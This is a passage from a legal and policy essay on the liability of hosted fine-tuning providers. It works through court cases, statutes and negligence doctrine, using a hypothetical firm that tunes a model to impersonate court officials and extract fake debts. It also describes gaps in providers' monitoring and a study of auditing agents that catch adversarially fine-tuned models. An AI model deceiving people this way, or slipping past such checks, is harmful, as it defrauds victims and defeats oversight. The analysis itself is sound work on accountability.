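Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, proposes a similar rule for AI systems that violate copyright or personality rights, which cover a person's reputation. Providers would normally become responsible when they receive a notice from a rights holder or a trusted third party. Riskier applications might require active monitoring. But Feng would exempt companies that supply models to other businesses, as many fine-tuning providers do, from having to find out about specific violations.

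The exemption makes sense for a supplier that can't see what its customers do, but less so for hosted fine-tuning, where the supplier receives the training data and runs the finished model. Feng bases the duties on how much control each company has, and by that standard a hosted provider should have more duties than an ordinary model supplier.

German law also distinguishes orders to stop a violation from compensation for it. The doctrine Feng describes for hosts mainly supports orders to stop. Such an order would have suited the founder, who wanted the suggestions removed, but the debt-collection victims need money.

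### Ultraman and Medusa

The court cases closest to hosted fine-tuning come from China. They concern LoRA (low-rank adaptation) models, which are small add-ons that people train on a few pictures to make an image model reliably draw one character or style.

In the Hangzhou litigation, users of an AI platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and used them to train add-ons to one of the platform's base models. Other users could then use the add-ons to make their own Ultraman pictures. The rights holder sued for 300,000 yuan in February 2024, according to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The platform argued that it only provided the tools and that users supplied all the training pictures.

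The Hangzhou Internet Court partly agreed. It found that the platform hadn't committed the infringement itself and had no general duty to review users' training images beforehand. But it held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement, because the platform should have known about it. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the court considered that Ultraman is famous and that the platform displayed the add-ons with infringing sample pictures on its home page, under headings such as "Recommendations" and "IP Works." The court also considered that the platform earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing models.

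The court also relied on how predictable the add-on's output was. An ordinary image model's pictures vary so unpredictably that its provider may have little idea what a user will get, but an Ultraman add-on consistently produces Ultraman. Training had made the result easier to foresee and prevent, which strengthened the case for expecting the platform to act. This reasoning matters well beyond copyright.

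The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of the claim. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that the platform also had to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, stop offering them and take measures against further infringement. According to Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI-generated content and copyright infringement in China*, the court refused to order the platform to remove everything related to Ultraman, since people can lawfully use the character for study or private enjoyment. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024.

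A Shanghai court reached the opposite result on November 3, 2025. A user named Li had used an AI platform's LoRA tool to train an add-on on images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it for others to use. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) reported that the court ordered Li to pay 50,000 yuan. The platform owed nothing. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, it had warned its users, set up a complaints process, promptly removed the infringing models and updated its screening.

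Both platforms let users train add-ons of protected characters, so the technology doesn't explain the different results. The Hangzhou platform had promoted the infringing models and stated in its terms that it wouldn't review uploads. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the evidence didn't clearly show that the platform had a prominent way to complain. It started blocking material only after the lawsuit, whereas the Shanghai platform could show that it had a working system before anyone sued.

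In an earlier case, where the user had not trained a model, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a different platform directly liable because its system produced Ultraman pictures in response to simple prompts. The court awarded 10,000 yuan in February 2024. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude from the three cases in *Intellectual Property 2026* that Chinese platforms are usually liable for users' infringement only if they are at fault, and that they have no general duty to review training data in advance.

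These rulings support a knowledge rule for fine-tuning, but Ultraman is an unusually easy case. Anyone who looked at the Hangzhou platform's home page could recognize him. The debt-collection firm's model had no public page and no sample picture, and most of its transcripts looked like customer service. A court would have to decide whether the provider should have recognized the fraud from a private file, which is much harder.

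### Laws for deepfakes and abuse images

Legislators have started to make liability for AI tools depend on what a company knows, in areas where hardly anyone defends the customer's purpose. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) lets people sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and disclosure of sexual deepfakes of them. The main offenders are often anonymous, overseas or judgment-proof, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, so the law also covers companies that support them, such as web hosts and payment processors.

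The bill sets out a procedure for proving knowledge. A victim or public prosecutor can send a company evidence that its services keep a deepfake pornography site running. If the company doesn't take all necessary steps to stop providing those services within 30 days, the court presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped the site. Instead of proving an exact loss, the victim can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for a work, or up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice. A victim with other proof can still show that the company knew earlier, so the 30 days don't give it immunity.

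A fine-tuning provider could fall under this rule if a deepfake site ran on a model it hosted. The provider wouldn't count as a deepfake pornography service, because that term covers only services whose primary purpose is making such material. The law also doesn't apply to conduct that Section 230 protects, so a provider might avoid liability by successfully arguing that it didn't create the images.

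Britain has used criminal law instead. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service designed for creating child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The section hadn't come into force by July 2026. The government's factsheet on the Act explains that offenders were fine-tuning ordinary models on abuse imagery and selling the results, and that the models themselves weren't illegal. In it, the government also promises that the offense won't criminalize AI developers.

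The wording is less reassuring for fine-tuning providers than that promise. A company accused of possessing or supplying such a model has a defense if it proves that it didn't know what the model was and had no reason to suspect, but this defense doesn't cover making or adapting one. A provider whose computers did the training would have to argue that it never adapted the model "for use" in creating abuse images, because only its customer had that purpose.

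Internet services have a separate exemption for storing information that a user provided. It applies if the service didn't know what the information was when it arrived and promptly removed it or blocked access after finding out. The exemption suits a website where people upload finished models, but it fits hosted fine-tuning badly because the user provides the training pictures and the service produces the model. The EU's rule for hosts has the same gap, which the drafters could have closed by mentioning models trained at a user's request.

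A companion offense under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, covers tools for making fake intimate images of people without their consent. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. The defendant has a defense if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent that use. Ignorance alone is not a defense unless the hosting exemption applies.

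### A complaint with no address

Each of the notices in *Cox* identified an internet connection. A copyright complaint about a website includes the address of the page. Someone who receives a threatening message from a fine-tuned model sees a false name, perhaps with a phone number and a link to a payment page, but nothing that shows which company trained the model or runs it.

California's deepfake law doesn't solve this problem, because the victim has to trace the supplier before sending the notice that starts the 30 days. The notice must name the deepfake service and describe in general terms how the recipient supports it. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model, which helps experts determine whether tuning caused a harmful output, but not which of thousands of tuned models produced it.

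Victims could start with the messaging service, which knows who opened the account and may be able to tell where the messages came from. They could also send the exact wording of the messages to the large model providers and ask each to search its logs. A match on several long sentences would be strong evidence. But a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days can't match a message from six weeks ago, and one that has promised not to store conversations has no logs to search. A law that relies on notice therefore needs to specify who must help with tracing and how long they must keep records.

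Even a traceable complaint can be wrong. The largest body of evidence on this comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample of 1,826 requests drawn from more than 108 million, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search. In 4.2 percent of the sample, the targeted material clearly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own, and 28.4 percent had features that raised clear questions about their validity. If the 4.2 percent rate held across the whole set, about 4.5 million requests were mistaken.

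Those numbers cover bulk complaints, many of them automated, and victims of fraud would probably write more carefully. But a wrongful notice about a tuned model could do more harm than a wrongful copyright notice, which usually removes one link, because it could cut off a whole service, such as Indeed's messages to job seekers. Providers should be able to ask for evidence before they act, and people who knowingly file false complaints should have to pay for the damage.

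The opposite problem is that companies ignore complaints. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

This was a small test of one website, and researchers made both the images and the accounts. Still, a split of 25 to zero is hard to attribute to chance. The most likely explanation is that X risked damages under copyright law if it ignored a notice, but not under its own policy. Congress has since required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. If providers face no liability for ignoring complaints about fine-tuned models used for fraud, a complaints page may be about as ineffective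 as X's nudity form, which got none of the images removed.

### Flags that nobody reads

A provider's software may flag the problem before any victim notices it. Suppose the scan of the firm's file produced a moderately high fraud score, the system recorded it, and the job went ahead because the score was just below the cutoff. No employee saw the score. The victims would say that the provider had known from the first day.

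Companies usually know things through their employees, and a number in a database isn't the same as a person's understanding. The error rate also matters. Suppose one training file in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the scan flags 90 percent of the fraudulent files and 2 percent of the honest ones. Among 100,000 files, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 1,998 honest ones, so the chance that a flagged file is fraudulent is

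90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3 percent.

A flagged file is about 43 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, but about 22 out of 23 flags are wrong. The fairest approach is to treat a flag as a warning that calls for a prompt review, not as knowledge of fraud. The provider has actual knowledge if someone reads the transcripts and understands them. If the provider leaves serious flags unread for weeks, a court could reasonably treat it as knowing what a quick look would have revealed.

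Any such rule gives providers a reason not to scan. Imagine that 100 fraudulent firms apply to each of two providers. One provider has its staff read the files, and they stop 90 of the firms but misjudge ten and let them through. The other provider reads nothing and accepts all 100. If reading a file counts as knowing what is in it, the careful provider faces ten lawsuits, while the careless one faces none despite accepting ten times as many fraudulent firms.

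Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by protecting hosts that investigate in good faith, though a host that finds something illegal still has to act. An equivalent rule for fine-tuning would excuse the careful provider for ten honest misjudgments but hold it liable if an employee recognized a fraud and approved the job anyway. That seems right, and victims would lose little, because the rule wouldn't protect a provider that understood what it was reading.

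Good-faith protection still gives a careless provider no reason to start looking for harmful models. The doctrine of willful blindness usually won't give it one either. A provider that promises its customers confidentiality, as AWS does for models tuned on Bedrock, has a legitimate business reason for not reading their files, and a court would struggle to call that a deliberate effort to avoid the truth about a particular customer. In *Cox*, Sotomayor similarly complained that the company was now free to stop sending warnings, because its liability no longer depended on them.

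The Hangzhou court was stricter, counting the platform's refusal to review uploads against it. That should worry providers whose contracts reserve the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor. But the court also treated the blocking the platform introduced after being sued as proof that it could have acted earlier. A company that expects this may postpone improvements until the case is over. Partly for that reason, American courts generally don't allow later precautions as evidence of earlier negligence, and a knowledge rule for AI should adopt the same limit.

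### The debt-collection case when knowledge decides

The two facts left open now determine almost everything. Suppose that the victims lost $10,000 a day for 40 days, which makes $400,000. A clear complaint, with screenshots and enough detail to trace the model, reached the provider after 15 days, when they had lost $150,000. The provider did nothing. If it counts as knowing from day *k* and the law gives it *g* days to act, the victims can recover

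$10,000 × (40 − *k* − *g*),

or nothing if the result is negative. The outcome depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | *k* | *g* | What the provider owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge isn't enough without intent, as in *Cox* | – | – | Nothing |
| Notice, with two days to act | 15 | 2 | $230,000 |
| Notice, with 30 days to act | 15 | 30 | Nothing |
| The provider should have known from the file | 0 | 0 | $400,000 |

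The second rule gives the best result on these facts. Two days is enough time to read the complaint, compare it with the transcripts and suspend the model, and a provider that lets the fraud continue after that has chosen to keep serving the model. The provider should therefore pay $230,000. If it had suspended the model within the two days, it would owe nothing and the victims would bear the $170,000 already lost.

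Whether the provider should have known from the file depends on the transcripts. If 1,000 of the 3,000 transcripts showed a model posing as a court official, and the provider had left a serious flag unread, the Hangzhou court's reasoning would support making it pay the full $400,000. If only ten did, and there was no flag or complaint, the provider would owe nothing because it didn't know and had no obvious reason to know.

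A firm that knew about the two-day rule could also work faster. If it had taken the same $400,000 in a single weekend, the money would have been gone before the first complaint reached anyone who could act.

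## What would a duty of reasonable care demand of a provider?

A duty of care can apply from the moment the customer uploads its file, before anyone complains. The provider must then take the precautions a reasonable company would take against foreseeable harm, even without a particular reason to suspect this customer. Whether it breached that duty depends mostly on how much a check would have cost and what it would have detected. In the United States, fraud victims often lose because they cannot establish that the provider owed them a duty of care when the only harm they risked was financial.

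### When a check is worth its cost

In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was aboard to call for help. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand reduced the problem to three quantities. The owner should have taken a precaution if

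B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. The harbor was crowded and busy, and keeping someone aboard during working hours would have cost little, so the owner bore part of the loss.

Suppose the provider in the debt-collection case could have had an employee read 30 randomly chosen transcripts from every training file. At a minute each and $40 an hour, B is $20 per file. Suppose also, as in the earlier scan example, that one file in 1,000 is fraudulent and that each fraud costs its victims $400,000. P is the chance that the check prevents a fraud, which depends on how often the check detects a fraudulent file. If 1,000 of the firm's 3,000 transcripts show a model posing as a court official, a sample of 30 will almost certainly include at least one. If only ten do, the chance is 9.6 percent.

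| Check | Cost (B) | Expected loss it prevents (P × L) | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 transcripts from every file, if 1,000 in 3,000 are fraudulent | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| 30 transcripts from every file, if 10 in 3,000 are fraudulent | $20 | $38 | Yes, narrowly |
| All 3,000 transcripts in every file | $2,000 | $400 at most | No |
| All 3,000 transcripts in a file that the scan flagged | $2,000 | About $17,200 | Yes |

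The last row is so different because a flag raises the chance of fraud from 0.1 percent to 4.3 percent. Reasonable care can therefore mean reading one customer's file in full and barely glancing at another's.

These figures are invented, and the narrow result in the second row would reverse if one file in 2,000 were fraudulent instead of one in 1,000. B should include more than wages, because honest customers wait longer for their models, and a hospital or law firm may object to a stranger reading its records. Hand wrote two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that the burden of care was the only one of his three quantities that could ever be estimated in numbers, and that often even it could not. American juries rarely see the formula, and the judge usually asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

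Victims also have to show that the missing check would probably have prevented their loss. When only ten transcripts are fraudulent, the $20 sample would miss the fraud nine times out of ten. A provider that skipped the sample may have been careless, but running it probably wouldn't have prevented the loss.

### What everyone else in the industry does

The provider might reply that its competitors don't read samples either. Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A gale had sunk two coal barges that two tugs were towing. The tugs would have taken shelter if they had received the radio forecasts, but they had no working receivers, and most tug companies didn't supply them. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Common practice is usually good evidence of what is reasonable, but courts make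 the final decision.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft listed fraud as a category in its tests of tuned models. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a provider sued by the debt-collection victims couldn't end the case by pointing to that shared omission. The victims would still need to show that a workable fraud check existed at a reasonable price, as radios did in 1928. After the 2023 experiments, the provider could hardly claim that the danger was unknown.

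Industry custom can also count against a provider. If most of the industry adopts a check and one provider omits it to save money, that provider will struggle to explain why the check was unreasonable.

### Guarding against someone else's crime

American courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing. One exception applies to people with a special relationship to the wrongdoer. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person.

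A more useful exception here is section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*. Under that section, a person's own conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes it possible. The provider trained the model and kept it running, so it did more than fail to stop the customer.

But courts are wary of applying this to ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article that defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, quotes an official comment on section 19. According to the comment, courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to find out whether customers have a driver's license, even though some will predictably drive badly.

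Two other cases show how much a court's answer can depend on the facts. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an information broker sold a man the workplace address of a woman he was stalking, and he killed her there. New Hampshire's highest court held that a broker owes a duty of care to the person whose information it sells if the sale creates a foreseeable risk of a crime against them. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), a swindler opened a bank account in a name that included "Bear Stearns," a well-known brokerage, and an investor sent $1 million to that account. A federal appeals court held that the bank owed the investor no duty of care because he wasn't its customer.

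Like Docusearch, the fine-tuning provider made something to order for the wrongdoer. But the debt-collection victims, like the investor, lost only money and had never dealt with the company they want to sue.

### A wider duty and an easier way to prove carelessness

If a developer carelessly builds an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, existing negligence law may leave the consumer with no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes changing the law. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs such as fraud if the agents were legal persons. The duty would extend to financial and emotional harm. Courts could also base the duty on what consumers and outsiders clearly expect of a safe model.

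The article also proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine." If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a victim could go to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan suggests that behavior might count as a malfunction if it would be a crime for a human, if it violates society's clear expectations of safety, or if it contradicts what the developer intended the model to do.

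The wider duty covers the debt-collection model fairly easily, because posing as a court official to collect invented debts is fraud when a person does it. The provider would therefore have to take reasonable care not to put such a model into service. A provider that took such care but was deceived would still not be liable.

The malfunction doctrine fits this case less well, although its wording could cover the model's conduct, which would be a crime for a human and contradicts the provider's ban on fraud. Inferring carelessness from bad behavior makes sense only if careful companies' models seldom behave that way. This model lied because the firm trained it to, and even a careful provider will sometimes accept a fraudulent customer. The lies are therefore strong evidence of the firm's intentions but weak evidence that the provider was careless. A court should require more evidence, such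 as a file in which every third transcript shows the fraud.

The doctrine fits better when the customer is an honest business. If the customer fine-tunes a model on harmless data and the model then threatens people, nobody wanted that behavior, and the provider holds most of the records that could explain it.

Ramakrishnan argues that developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, but leaves open how far that liability should extend. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to limit the duty and dismiss many such claims early, so that developers don't withhold useful capabilities for fear of lawsuits. In one example, a university takes a copy of a model's weights and carelessly tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. Ramakrishnan argues that the original developer shouldn't be strictly liable for a wrong diagnosis if it had no reason to expect the university to be careless.

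That seems right for a model the developer no longer controls. But as the same article points out, a developer that offers fine-tuning through an API controls the whole process, so it has less excuse for carelessness.

### Duties that a regulator enforces

In a negligence suit, a court examines one decision about one customer after someone has been hurt, but a regulator can examine the provider's whole system before any injury occurs. Europe already imposes system-wide duties of this kind on online platforms.

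Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year. Under Article 35, they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also applies to smaller services. It requires companies that let users share content with one another to assess the risk of illegal content and run proportionate systems to reduce it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

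Neither law was written for fine-tuning services, and an ordinary fine-tuning service would fall outside these duties, but the same approach would suit them. An inspector could ask why a provider's tests have no fraud category, or how long serious flags go unread, without tracing a particular message to a particular model. A violation wouldn't depend on how much money a fraudulent customer stole.

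As with the AI Act, however, the fines wouldn't go to the debt-collection victims. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets a service's users seek compensation when the service breaks the law, but the victims never used the fine-tuning service. Regulation can still help them indirectly, because in many American states breaking a safety statute counts as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person.

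American regulatory proposals mostly concern much larger dangers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). A $400,000 fraud is far from catastrophic in the Act's sense. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

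### Who should carry the duty?

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects that the law still treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Fine-tuning changes what the model will do and how risky it is, so Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" and would assign liability according to who has the ability to control the change. The proposal has five parts:

- control as the basis for deciding who is responsible;
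- a duty of care that lasts through the whole fine-tuning process and adapts as it goes on;
- a separate set of liability rules for data;
- an objective test of whether someone should have foreseen that the model would gain new capabilities;
- a requirement to disclose risks and keep records.

If duty follows control, both companies would have a duty from the start of hosted fine-tuning, because the customer controls what the examples say and the provider decides whether to train on them. The provider's share would grow at the testing stage, when it can withhold the model, and would continue for as long as it hosts the fine-tuned model. The record-keeping rule would stop providers from deleting training files that victims may need as evidence.

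Control doesn't divide responsibility as neatly as this suggests, since either company could have stopped the debt-collection scheme alone. A provider can also give up control by letting customers download their models, which Thinking Machines already allows with Tinker. If responsibility ended with control, the provider would shed most of its responsibility this way. The rule would need to require care in the decision to hand over a model. A provider that ignores a serious flag and then gives the customer the model's weights shouldn't be better off than one that kept the model and could still shut it down.

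In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) ask which companies a regulator should target, focusing mainly on the EU and Britain. "Upstream" developers make the original models, and "downstream" developers, including customers who fine-tune, modify them. The researchers expect that rules will be needed to make upstream developers reduce the risks of modification. Such rules might require certain safeguards or limit what customers can change.

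Direct rules for customers would be harder to write and enforce. Customers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the world, and are growing in number. Many don't have enough access to the underlying model to find out how their tuning has changed it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance. Regulators should be ready to add narrow duties, such as testing a modified model for dangerous capabilities, for customers who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

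The debt-collection example supports their conclusion. A company that plans to dissolve after stealing $400,000 won't file an honest risk report, whereas its provider has an office, a bank balance and a reason to obey the regulator. But Williams and colleagues recognize that upstream developers can't predict every modification and may become too restrictive if they are responsible for all of them. A provider might then refuse every debt collector, since it would lose only a fee by turning away an honest one.

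### Washington's competing proposals

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

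That position is hard to reconcile with the White House's March recommendation that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. It also doesn't resolve cases involving tuned models, where the provider and the customer can each call the other the creator. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

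The most detailed answer in the U.S. Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would let victims sue a developer in federal court for failing to use reasonable care in a system's design, which it defines to include choosing training data, testing and fine-tuning. It covers financial injury, so the debt-collection victims could claim their lost money. The bill would also allow strict liability claims for defective systems.

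It divides responsibility between developers and deployers, meaning anyone who uses or operates a system. A deployer is liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses the system or substantially modifies it. A modification is substantial only if it changes the system's purpose, use or design, and the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it when the product left its control. The debt-collection firm would be liable for intentional misuse. An honest business that tuned its model in a way the provider had authorized would not have made a substantial modification, and a court would usually have to dismiss the case against that business if the provider was a solvent defendant.

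The wording fits hosted fine-tuning awkwardly because the tuned model never leaves the provider's control. The bill also lets victims collect from the deployer if the developer can't pay, but it has no matching rule for a deployer that has disappeared. When both contributed to the harm, each "may be held jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the full amount, but here it seems that a provider found 10 percent responsible would pay only $40,000 of the $400,000.

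Representative Lori Trahan's proposal would put more of the burden on developers. On October 7, 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers for harm done by their AI agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A provider couldn't then defend itself by showing that it had read its sample of 30 transcripts. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a standard closer to negligence, under which developers would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

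Several other senators from both parties called for makers and users to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses an advanced model, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Senator Blackburn's draft from March would put a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. An earlier summary that Ramakrishnan quotes describes the developers' duty as preventing harm "to users," which might exclude the people who received the fake court demands.

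The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill that would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably alters it." Customers routinely alter models by fine-tuning them, so a provider that sells the service would find it hard to call an alteration unforeseeable. The bill would also void contracts between businesses that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, which might make much of the indemnity that providers now demand from their customers unenforceable.

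### Vague standards, hindsight and inexpert courts

An engineer can't tell from a legal duty of "reasonable care" whether to sample 30 transcripts or 300. A large company can hire lawyers to estimate what the duty requires, but a start-up may stop offering the service. Defenders of the standard usually reply that drivers and hospitals have long been held to it, and that a vague rule can adapt to new facts.

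Published standards can supply some of the missing detail. A provider that follows a respected one, such as NIST's risk framework, has good evidence that it was careful. Legislators have to decide how much that evidence should count. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a company that follows the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, breaking an applicable official safety rule would make a system defective, but obeying it would count in the developer's favor without deciding the case. The American approach is better for fine-tuning, at least while the standards are new, because a court could still find that a provider should have noticed an obvious gap in them.

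Hindsight is a more serious problem. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Kim Kamin and the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost, but most of those who knew a flood had happened thought the city should have paid.

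A jury in the debt-collection case would have the same difficulty. It would compare a $20 check with a $400,000 loss, although the provider had to decide whether to check 100,000 files at a total cost of $2 million. If each fraudulent file contained only ten bad transcripts, the checks would prevent about $3.8 million in losses. They would still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin than the jury would suppose. A provider that records its reasons when it chooses its checks, including the error rates and costs it expects, will find it easier to argue later that its choice was sensible.

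Judges and jurors also know little about training language models. They know little about surgery or aircraft either and rely on expert witnesses, but in those fields they have many earlier cases to guide them. The Institute for Law & AI warned senators that courts, which can consider only the facts in front of them, may respond slowly. Some scholars, including Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, suggest holding AI developers to a professional standard like that of doctors. Courts usually let doctors' own customs define careful medicine, so juries don't have to make the technical judgment themselves. For fine-tuning, this would let providers defend themselves by showing that they followed industry custom, a defense the court rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*.

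Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A provider that measures how often its scan misses fraud creates a document that the next plaintiff can use. Negligence law can treat a failure to investigate as careless, but victims would struggle to prove what the investigation would have found. Largely for this reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits can't replace a regulator with the power to make companies investigate.

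### The debt-collection case under a duty of care

In many American states today, the provider would probably not be liable for negligence, however careless it was, because the victims lost only money. Suppose instead that a court recognizes the wider duty or that Congress passes a law covering financial harm.

If 1,000 of the 3,000 transcripts showed a fake court official, a $20 sample would have stopped the job. In that case, the provider was careless and its carelessness caused the whole loss. It owes $400,000 under joint and several liability, or $40,000 if it owes only a 10 percent share. It owes the same amount whether the firm took the money over 40 days or in one weekend.

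If only ten transcripts did, and the scan raised no flag, the victims can't show that a sample would probably have found those transcripts, so the provider owes nothing for accepting the file. But the duty of reasonable care continues after that, and if the provider then ignored a clear complaint on day 15, it would owe the same $230,000 as under the two-day notice rule.

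## Should providers have to monitor training data and the use of tuned models?

Under a duty of care, a court decides after the harm which checks the provider should have run. A legislature could instead decide beforehand, by requiring every provider to monitor its customers. The case for such a requirement depends largely on how many harmful fine-tuning jobs the available checks catch and how many honest customers they wrongly flag.

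### What Microsoft and OpenAI check now

Besides scanning the training file and testing the finished model, both companies monitor live use.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training file | Scans for four kinds of harm and fails the job above a set severity | Rejects some files as unsafe |
| Finished model | Scores simulated conversations for the same four harms | Tests 13 categories, each with its own pass mark |
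| If the model fails | Names the categories and invites the customer to resubmit | Names the categories and blocks deployment |
| Live use | Filters messages and looks for patterns of abuse | Logs use for abuse monitoring and, from GPT-5 on, sorts requests by risk |
| If the alarms continue | Emails the customer, usually hears its explanation, then may suspend it | Sends a warning, then cuts off access, usually after seven days |

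Microsoft sets the thresholds for its first two checks, and customers can't change them. OpenAI explains less about its file check. Its tuning guide doesn't describe it, and a customer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI had never clearly explained what triggers a rejection.

Once a model is in use, Microsoft scores each customer's pattern of behavior and gives more weight to severe or repeated problems. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged messages. Employees read them only if the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review, but Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

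It is unclear how much of OpenAI's live monitoring covers tuned models. OpenAI describes its risk scoring as a check on GPT-5 and later models, but its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI promises checks on "all fine-tuned models," but this may refer only to the tests before release.

The debt-collection model might pass all of these checks, because neither company's tests cover fraud and the live blocks OpenAI describes currently concern biology and chemistry. A law that required providers to monitor without specifying which harms to look for could leave fraud unchecked.

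### How many harmful jobs a good check catches

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the best public test of a broader check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 the training file, the original model and the tuned one. It investigated as a human auditor might, then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran it 20 times on each of 13 tuned models, of which eight were harmful models built from published attacks and five were trained on benign data. OpenAI's ordinary moderation software flagged nothing in most of the training files for the harmful models.

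The auditor's success depended on what it could use. These are the detection rates when the researchers set the threshold so that about 1 percent of audits of honest models raised a false alarm:

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training file | 23.1% |
| The file, questions, and harmful requests adapted to what the file taught | 47.7% |
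| All of these, a summary of the whole file, and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The most useful lesson for a regulator is that the provider should examine the training file and the tuned model together. Standard questions alone missed most of the harm, but the auditor could form a suspicion from the training examples and then test it on the model.

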